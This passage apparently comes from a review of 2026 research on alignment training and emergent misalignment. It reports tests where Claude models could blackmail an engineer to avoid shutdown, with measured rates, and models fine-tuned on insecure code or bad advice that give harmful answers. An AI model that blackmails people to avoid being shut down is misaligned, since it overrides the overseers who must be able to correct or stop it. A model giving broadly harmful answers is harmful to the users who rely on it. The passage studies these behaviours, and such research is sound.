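Developers would like good behaviour to spread as easily as bad behaviour does. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent.

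When the answers also explained the values behind the choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and training on nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1 per cent. But this training did little to improve behaviour on broader audits that the researchers had kept separate.

A dataset of about 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) worked as well on the test as the larger set of dilemmas, which had 85 million, and better on the audits. In the smaller dataset, users described their own ethical dilemmas and Claude gave them careful advice, so Claude itself never faced a temptation. The quality of the answers was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution (the company's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

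Training on texts about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs also cut the blackmail rate, from 65 to 19 per cent. Vetter's web pages had no such effect, but they were about people and villains in general, while these texts described AI systems and Claude in particular. Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude, as though some of its good behaviour was tied to the Claude character.

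Alignment training is not typically this successful. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The inference account suggests a reason. A bad answer from a helpful assistant is strong evidence about the writer because it is surprising, but a refusal to blackmail someone is weak evidence because almost any writer might refuse. The reasons given for a refusal are stronger evidence, which would fit the better results from answers that gave reasons. None of these experiments tested the inference account's explanation directly.

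### How far the likeness to stereotyping goes

The misaligned answers look like a stereotype of a bad person. Most people who give poor advice about brakes would not also recommend robbing a bank, so a model that links the two exaggerates any connection between them. The stated purpose of the code also changed GPT-4o's behaviour, much as an innocent explanation can change someone's opinion of a suspicious act.

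The likeness is weaker in how the change spreads. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on insecure code or bad advice, then tested them on 822 ordinary questions that a model could answer harmfully. Before training, they had measured how far each question's embedding was from the centroid of the training questions. Questions nearer the centroid got more harmful answers after training, and the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73. They grouped the questions and reported the best layer for each model, which probably makes the correlation look stronger, but the pattern appeared in many layers.

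When the researchers told the original models to act evil, the answers were more harmful on average than those of the fine-tuned models, but the harm had almost no consistent relation to distance from the average of the examples. In the fine-tuned models, the harm was strongest near that average. This looks more like ordinary generalisation from a prototype than a switch to a general evil persona, which should have produced the same pattern as the instruction to act evil. Wording also mattered, since rewriting bad medical advice as computer code with the same content made it much less effective at causing misalignment.

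Costa and Vicente asked four models to play 100 characters, such as a Himalayan tour guide, and to rate moral statements from 0 to 5. GPT-4o answered 0 or 5 19 per cent of the time before fine-tuning, 48 per cent after training on secure code and 73 per cent after training on insecure code. Its answers in the same role also became less stable, although it still followed simple instructions perfectly.

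They call this *persona-model collapse*, a loss of the ability to keep characters distinct. Fine-tuning on secure code had some of the same effect, so part of the loss comes from fine-tuning in general. But ordinary models playing toxic characters gave low ratings to care and fairness, while most of the models fine-tuned on insecure code, answering as themselves, still rated both highly. A stereotypical bad person doesn't care about others, so these models had taken on only part of the character.
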